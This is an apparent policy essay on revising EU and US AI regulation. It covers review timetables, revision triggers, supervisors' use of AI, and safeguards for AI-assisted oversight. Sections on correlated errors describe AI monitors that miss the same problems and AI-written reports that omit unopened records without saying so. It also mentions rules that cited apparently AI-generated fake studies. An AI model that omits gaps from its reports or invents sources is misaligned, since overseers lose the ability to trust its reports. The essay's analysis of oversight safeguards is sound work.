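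Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts shows that lawmakers postponed the duties but did not change the review dates. The reviews will therefore be based on much less experience.

| Review | Due | Months of high-risk duties in listed fields, as first planned | Months now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, and the fields on the high-risk list | 2 August 2028, then every four years | 24 | 8 |
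| The whole Act | 2 August 2029, then every four years | 36 | 20 |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 |

The duties for AI in regulated products will begin on the day the 2028 evaluation is due. If the Commission found a serious fault in the 2029 review and proposed an amendment, the new rule would apply in 2032, after two years of legislating and one of preparation.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly check, reached the Parliament and the Council in May 2026. Officials had examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database covering January 2024 to May 2025, consulted national governments, and collected 547 responses from the public. The newest incident was almost a year old when the report came out, because compiling and reviewing the evidence under this law took that long.

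Most of the governments that answered saw no need to change either list, mainly because they had too little practical experience of the rules. The Commission marked several uses for monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection and tenant screening. It also found a clear gap in the Act's bans, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus added a ban on such systems that took effect on 2 December 2026, 18 months after the period covered by the incident data.

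This is the nearest the Act has come to completing a reporting loop, and 18 months is fast. But lawmakers had probably settled most of the text by the time the report arrived, four weeks before the Parliament's final vote, so they may have been responding to the same public scandals rather than to the report. The example also suggests which harms come to lawmakers' attention quickly. The OECD database relies mostly on press coverage, and journalists are much more likely to write about fake nude images than about a five-year decline in how many mistakes caseworkers catch.

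### Experience or pressure?

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties before anyone had to comply with them, which raises the question of what lawmakers could have learned. The European Parliament and Council explain in the law's preamble that standards were late and governments were slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also say that consultations showed a need for clearer rules, and that the changes do not reduce protection.

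Critics disagree about what was wrong with the Omnibus. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that political commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the plan to revise the Act, after the administration had reportedly pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. Groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that giving in could expose Europeans to serious risks. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought the EU time.

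The official reasons for the delay are credible, since the standards were late and companies would have had to guess how to comply. Political pressure may still explain why lawmakers postponed the duties instead of, for example, starting with the largest companies. It was useful for lawmakers to learn that the EU wasn't ready to apply the high-risk rules, but under either explanation they didn't learn whether those rules protect job applicants or make recruiters more careful.

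Companies already had some experience with one amended duty, which since February 2025 had required them to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Under the Omnibus, they now only have to take measures that support this understanding. Lawmakers cited companies' experience and data on the burden for small firms, but no evidence of whether the duty had improved anyone's understanding. An experimentalist review would have required evidence of both the burden and the effect, because a burdensome duty may be worth keeping if it works.

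Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are uneasy about how certain both sides were. They consider revising AI rules in light of experience a crucial feature of regulation. They are right, but this makes it more important to record why each change was made. Otherwise, readers can't tell from the amended text whether a change was a concession to a powerful government or a lesson from hospitals.

### What the figures on AI's pace can tell a regulator

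AI has changed a great deal while the EU has been writing and postponing these rules. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI put its total across all products at 1.2 billion, so ChatGPT itself grew by at most about half in the last of those years. Its growth has slowed, perhaps because so many people already use it.

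Capability has risen faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having a system work out how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

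Neither the number of users nor a test score measures a loss of human influence. Someone asking for a recipe counts as one user, and so does an official who approves whatever the AI drafts. Many users also gain control over their affairs. A test score shows what a model can do, but influence depends on what institutions let it decide and whether anyone can overrule it. A council that uses the best model available and checks its work carefully could keep more influence over its decisions than a neighbour that hands everything to a cheap model from 2024.

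The figures are still useful for setting the review timetable. A regulator who assumed in March that AI could not cope with unfamiliar tasks would have been wrong by November, before a yearly review was due. Rules that depend on such assumptions need more frequent review than rules about a citizen's right to appeal.

### Faster decisions under a slow law

Officials can revise some rules without reopening the law. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines, and the AI Office can revise the code for general-purpose models. The Commission can also add a use to the high-risk list by a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This could be more than a year faster than ordinary legislation.

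But the new use must fall within one of eight fields and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Software that writes most of a country's news, for instance, doesn't obviously fit any of them. Guidance can explain a duty but can't create one. The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to impose a common template for plans to monitor high-risk systems. The Commission is meant to publish a voluntary template instead. That gives companies more flexibility and spares the Commission a formal procedure, but it will make the companies' monitoring results harder to compare.

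### Deciding in advance what will trigger a change

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* points out that four prominent frameworks, including the AI Act and NIST's, have ways to adapt but do not specify what information should lead to a change. The Commission's first yearly report only partly fills this gap, because it gives legal criteria for adding a high-risk use, such as the severity of the harm and how widely people use the system, but no thresholds. When one government suggested covering AI that helps decide who gets a driving or firearms licence, the Commission replied that there was "scant evidence" for it, without saying how much evidence would be enough.

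The paper says this vagueness isn't necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance and regulators need discretion. It also warns that waiting for complete evidence can be very damaging when harm spreads quickly, because the harm from delay multiplies while the losses from an early precaution often only add up. A trigger that requires regulators to make a decision but leaves the choice to them would address both points. For example, if staff in a city corrected fewer than 80% of planted errors in two consecutive audits, the welfare ministry would have three months to either apply a remedy it had already published or explain publicly why it would not.

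Requiring two failed audits in a row limits false alarms, but it means waiting for the second audit. If a city with careful staff has a 5% chance of failing any one audit by bad luck, its chance of failing two in a row is 0.25%, provided the errors are independent. Having the legislature approve the possible remedies beforehand would save more time than dropping the second audit. If deciding took three months instead of two years, the revision lag in the worked example would fall from 4.5 years to 2.75, and a use that doubled yearly would grow about sevenfold during that lag instead of 23-fold.

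A trigger should depend on something the regulated companies can't control. In the original Omnibus proposal, the high-risk duties for listed fields would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies help write those standards, so some would have had a reason to delay them. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which also let everyone know when to be ready.

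### Expiry dates and interim powers

An expiry date forces a decision because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. The AI Act contains a weak version of this. The Commission's power to adopt most delegated acts lasts for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The main question in designing an expiry date is who benefits if nobody acts. If a protection lapses by default, its opponents only have to block the vote to renew it. It would be safer to put the expiry date on the permission to automate instead. A city could let AI draft benefit decisions for three years and renew the permission only after passing a drill and publishing its audit results. If the city forgot to renew it or the council deadlocked, caseworkers would go back to drafting the decisions. This works only while the city still has enough caseworkers to do so,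 so the drills would have to come well before the permission ended.

An interim power lets a regulator hold a situation steady while others decide what to do about it. Suppose a regulator could stop employers from extending unreviewed rejections to more applicants as soon as it had reviewed the reports. If the freeze lasted through the three years it took to decide on a revision and apply it, a use that doubled yearly would have grown 2.8-fold by the end instead of 23-fold. Employers already using the system could continue, so the freeze would mainly affect those who wanted to expand. A regulator could misuse this power, or leave a freeze in place because lifting it felt risky. Each freeze should therefore require a published reason, end after six months unless the regulator renews it, and be open to challenge in court.

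### The price of frequent revision

People can't rely on a duty that keeps changing. *Between Niti and Nyaya* gives an American example. In 2024, federal rules required agencies to tell people when AI was involved in certain decisions and to let them opt out. The rules that replaced them in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and the opt-out, so anyone who had learned to look for the notice could no longer count on getting one. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the act's main duties had taken effect.

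Companies also learn to expect delays when regulators postpone deadlines. A firm that spent money preparing for the EU's August 2026 deadline was worse off than a competitor that waited, expecting a delay. After two or three postponements, it becomes sensible to expect another, and deadlines no longer push companies to prepare.

Every revision also gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the rules. A large developer can send the same team of lawyers to each consultation, while a claimants' group may be able to afford only one. The developer's advantage grows with the number of consultations, even if each is fair. Civil society groups that had campaigned for the AI Act were defending it again little more than a year after it entered into force.

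These drawbacks are a reason to revise some parts of the system more often than others. Technical tests and guidance can change every year, because few people make long-term plans that depend on them and mistakes are easy to correct. The right to challenge a decision and the main measures of human influence should last for decades. For the rules in between, such as which uses count as high-risk, a legislature could schedule regular revisions and allow earlier ones only when a published trigger has been met. Lobbyists would still push for changes at each scheduled revision, but between revisions both they and the legislature would need evidence to reopen the rules.

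## Using AI inside supervision

Part of the delay between a local report and a new rule comes from paperwork. In the example of the law on unreviewed job rejections, officials spent half a year compiling reports and another half year reviewing them. If AI cut each step to a month and the legislature still took two years to decide, the law would apply after about 3.7 years instead of 4.5. A use of AI that doubled every year would grow 13-fold in that time instead of 23-fold.

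Supervisory technology is the software, including AI, that regulators use to collect, check and analyse information. Its main benefit is probably that it lets them check more of the information they receive. Suppose a ministry's staff have time to read 5% of the reports they receive and spot 90% of the problems in those. They find 4.5% of all the problems. A tool that checks every report and misses 20% of the problems finds 80%. A regulator that refused to use AI would therefore miss many problems it could have found.

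### What AI can do at each stage

Regulators can collect data directly instead of waiting for a yearly return. If the city that drafts its housing support decisions with AI gave the welfare ministry access to its logs, the ministry could see every week how many drafts caseworkers had changed. The city would also find it harder to leave its two worst offices out of the data. Supervisors can also use information that nobody sent them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a tool called Delphi that looks for early signs of risk in market and social media data, according to the consultancy iason.

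AI can help supervisors read the reports they receive. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey for the Bank for International Settlements, describes a payments supervisor that receives long auditors' reports as scans, slides and tables. The supervisor's application extracts the text, summarises it by topic and rates each company's compliance, so that staff can choose which companies to examine. AI can also reduce language barriers. Of the 113 banking groups that the ECB supervised directly in January 2025, 32 had asked for its formal decisions in an official language other than English.

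Another authority in Prenio's survey is developing a tool that analyses the minutes of banks' board meetings to find anomalies. It estimates how far each director dominates the discussion and how diverse the opinions are, and will track each director's engagement over time. An AI regulator could adapt this tool to look for signs that people still influence decisions, by checking whether councillors still discuss alternatives to an AI's draft before they approve it.

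A third authority has built a trial tool that can compare a bank with its peers and find similar problems in past inspections. Software like this could quickly connect serious incident reports filed under the EU AI Act about rival hiring tools, even if the reports came from six countries in six languages.

The last stages are consultation and drafting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to an article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

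### How far financial supervisors have got

In early 2025, 32 of the 42 financial authorities in Prenio's survey were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were using it. They mostly used it for basic tasks such as summarising, translating and editing. Only one authority had a tool that staff needed in order to complete a supervisory process.

Use has since grown quickly. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* reports that 24.2% of supervisors used AI in its 2025 survey and more than 75% in 2026, though only 35 institutions answered the question. Other surveys suggest that most of this use is limited. S&P Global cites the Cambridge SupTech Lab's finding that 2% of supervisors had deployed generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial firms. Authorities in poorer countries are also less likely to use supervisory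 technology of any kind. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use some, compared with 53% elsewhere.

Supervisors also know little about how the firms they oversee use AI, and better software would not help an authority that does not collect this data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) warns that private companies are deploying advanced AI faster than supervisors can build the capacity to oversee it. Only 24% of the authorities it surveyed collect data on AI use in their industry, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

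There is much less evidence that AI improves supervision than that supervisors are adopting it. In 2025 the ECB added large language models to Athena, its platform for analysing text, and introduced AI assistants for data queries and document reviews. It also finished its yearly assessments of banks six weeks earlier than before, but it was reforming the whole process at the time, so AI's contribution is unclear. A more direct test used the ECB's own financial stability reports from 2004 to 2025. GPT-based models were better than older methods at isolating the risks that the reports stated explicitly, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*, but finding risks that a report leaves out is harder.

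### Governments that draft rules with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, a much larger role than summarising. At a demonstration the previous month, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a complete draft could be ready for White House review in 30 days. But the document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the actual text of the rule.

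Drafting a rule quickly saves little time if the rule fails in court. In September 2026, a federal judge halted new rules from the US health department that cut grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources* that the judge found the rules cited studies that appeared not to exist and might be AI-generated.

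Virginia offers a more favourable example, although AI can account for only part of the result. *ORM Achievements*, from the state's Office of Regulatory Management, reports that Virginia has cut or streamlined more than 35.7% of its regulatory requirements and that review in the governor's office is 88% faster than in the past. According to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), the reduction had already reached 26.8% when the governor ordered the use of AI agents in July 2025. About three quarters of the reduction therefore came before the order. The figures don't show what happened to the people the removed requirements had protected.

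Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that US agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, so people who might challenge a rule on that ground lack the information to do so. She accepts that AI can legitimately help but insists that "policy decisions are human terrain" (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). The same secrecy would damage an experimentalist regime, because nobody could tell whether a new clause came from the local reports or from the model.

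### When two systems miss the same problem

Suppose the city's AI writes its yearly report, and the ministry's AI checks the report against the case records. Each system misses a given problem 20% of the time. If *p* is that miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' errors, then:

chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With independent errors, 4% of problems would get past both systems. A correlation of 0.6 would raise that to 4% + 0.6 × 16%, or 13.6%, so 136 out of 1,000 problems would go unnoticed instead of 40. The ministry's AI would miss 68% of the problems that the city's AI had missed, which are the ones the ministry most needs it to catch.

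In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten language models as judges of other AI systems' output and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones, for the same reason that 400 local reports with correlated errors were worth only about 19. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support it. A ministry that ranked cities with a panel of AI judges could make the same mistake.

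Buying AI from a different company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to mix suppliers. But it also found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated across two kinds of AI judge and across vendors.

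Better models could still reduce the number of missed problems. If two systems each missed 5% of problems, about 3.1% would get past both even with a correlation of 0.6, compared with 4% for two independent systems that each miss 20%. But the remaining failures would be harder to find. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as the models' mistakes become more alike. Models could easily all miss a slow loss of influence if none has learned to treat it as a problem.

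### What an AI-written report leaves out

An AI-written report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a city's AI can't open the file of audit results from one of the city's six offices. It could write an accurate report on the other five, and a reader who had never seen the list of offices would not notice the gap. A regulator could guard against this by requiring every report to list the records the AI failed to open and the questions it could not answer.

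Repeated summarising also loses information. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it explained that models have traditionally summarised their own work during long sessions, and that each summary can leave out why a fix failed. An experimentalist regime needs that kind of detail. If a report is summarised at each step from an office to the city, the region, the ministry and the EU, and each summary keeps 90% of the important points, about 66% are left at the end. OpenAI's remedy was to let the model keep notes that it doesn't have to compress repeatedly. Supervisors could likewise work from the original reports and use the summaries only as an index to them.

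### Officials who approve what they are shown

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the Transportation Department's plan goes beyond using AI to support decisions and lets AI make them. One department employee thought a presenter envisioned that staff would "proofread this machine product". The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

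In studies of public decisions, people sometimes followed an algorithm's advice and sometimes overrode it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes an experiment with the PSA, a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Other studies in the review found that people often overrode the advice. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

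Overriding the advice also doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm, but it also cites evidence that bias may explain some departures from the algorithm's advice, since Black convicts received longer sentences. The overrule rate alone is therefore as ambiguous for judges as for the retailer's recruiters.

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice are more informative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Training may explain the difference, although the cadets differed from the public in other ways and were no more willing to follow correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming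 from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort.

The effort of overriding the AI is likely to be a bigger problem in supervision than in most of these studies. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can choose differently, but an official who disagrees with a 40-page draft rule may have to rewrite it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers. A manager who counted only how many drafts each official cleared per week would undermine both measures. The office responsible for detecting a loss of human influence could then lose human influence over its own work, even if an official still signed every page.

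### Comparing the safeguards

Using different models for the city and the ministry is cheap, but it would only reduce shared errors, not eliminate them. If it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.6 to the 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found, 7.4% of problems would get past both systems instead of 13.6%. The ministry would also need to know which model the city used, including any model inside a product sold under another company's name.

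People who read a random sample of files without AI can find mistakes that every model makes. If 3% of the files that the ministry's AI has passed contain a problem, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample at two hours a file would take one person five weeks. It also helps staff keep the skills they would need to take over from the AI. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify shared mistakes.

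Planted errors can be used to test whether supervisors are paying attention, as they are with the city's caseworkers. A tester could remove one office from an AI-written summary and see whether anyone asks about it. This takes less work than reading 100 files, but it finds only the kinds of failure the tester thought of.

Published logs would let outsiders see which model an agency used, what it proposed and what officials changed. They would help courts and claimants' groups to ask why an official had accepted a proposal. But officials could make cosmetic edits to look independent of the model, and an agency may not have the logs to publish. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the rules US agencies use to buy commercial products are badly suited to obtaining audit logs and training data from AI suppliers. Agencies should agree on access to the logs with suppliers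 before signing a contract.

If a ministry can adopt only one of these safeguards, it should choose the random sample, because only that can reveal an unexpected problem that the models share.

### What to automate

The risk depends partly on the kind of mistake the AI makes. Wrongly flagging a report wastes an hour of an official's time, but if the AI wrongly clears one, nobody may look at it again. A regulator can therefore let AI add reports to the list for investigation at fairly low risk, but should be much more careful about letting it remove them.

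| Stage | What AI can do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures | Nearly all of it | The choice of figures, and audits at the source |
| Translating and sorting reports | Nearly all of it | The originals, and a random sample to read |
| Finding anomalies | Flag files for investigation | The decision to close a file |
| Comparing local units | Prepare figures and find similar cases | Peer review of the differences |
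| Summarising consultations | Group similar comments | Reading a sample, including unusual comments |
| Drafting revisions | Write the text after officials choose a remedy | The remedy and the reasons for it |
| Setting goals and measures | Supply evidence and check calculations | The decision |

Officials should set goals and measures themselves, even if AI would do it well. An AI system asked to choose measures might choose whatever the logs already record, such as how quickly the city decides claims, and leave out whether claimants feel able to challenge a decision. After a few cycles, people would be judging AI's effect on their influence by standards that AI had chosen. The ministry, the council, caseworkers and claimants could each write down what they want to change before they open an AI's proposal, and keep this as a record. They could then use the AI to look for weaknesses in their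 ideas.
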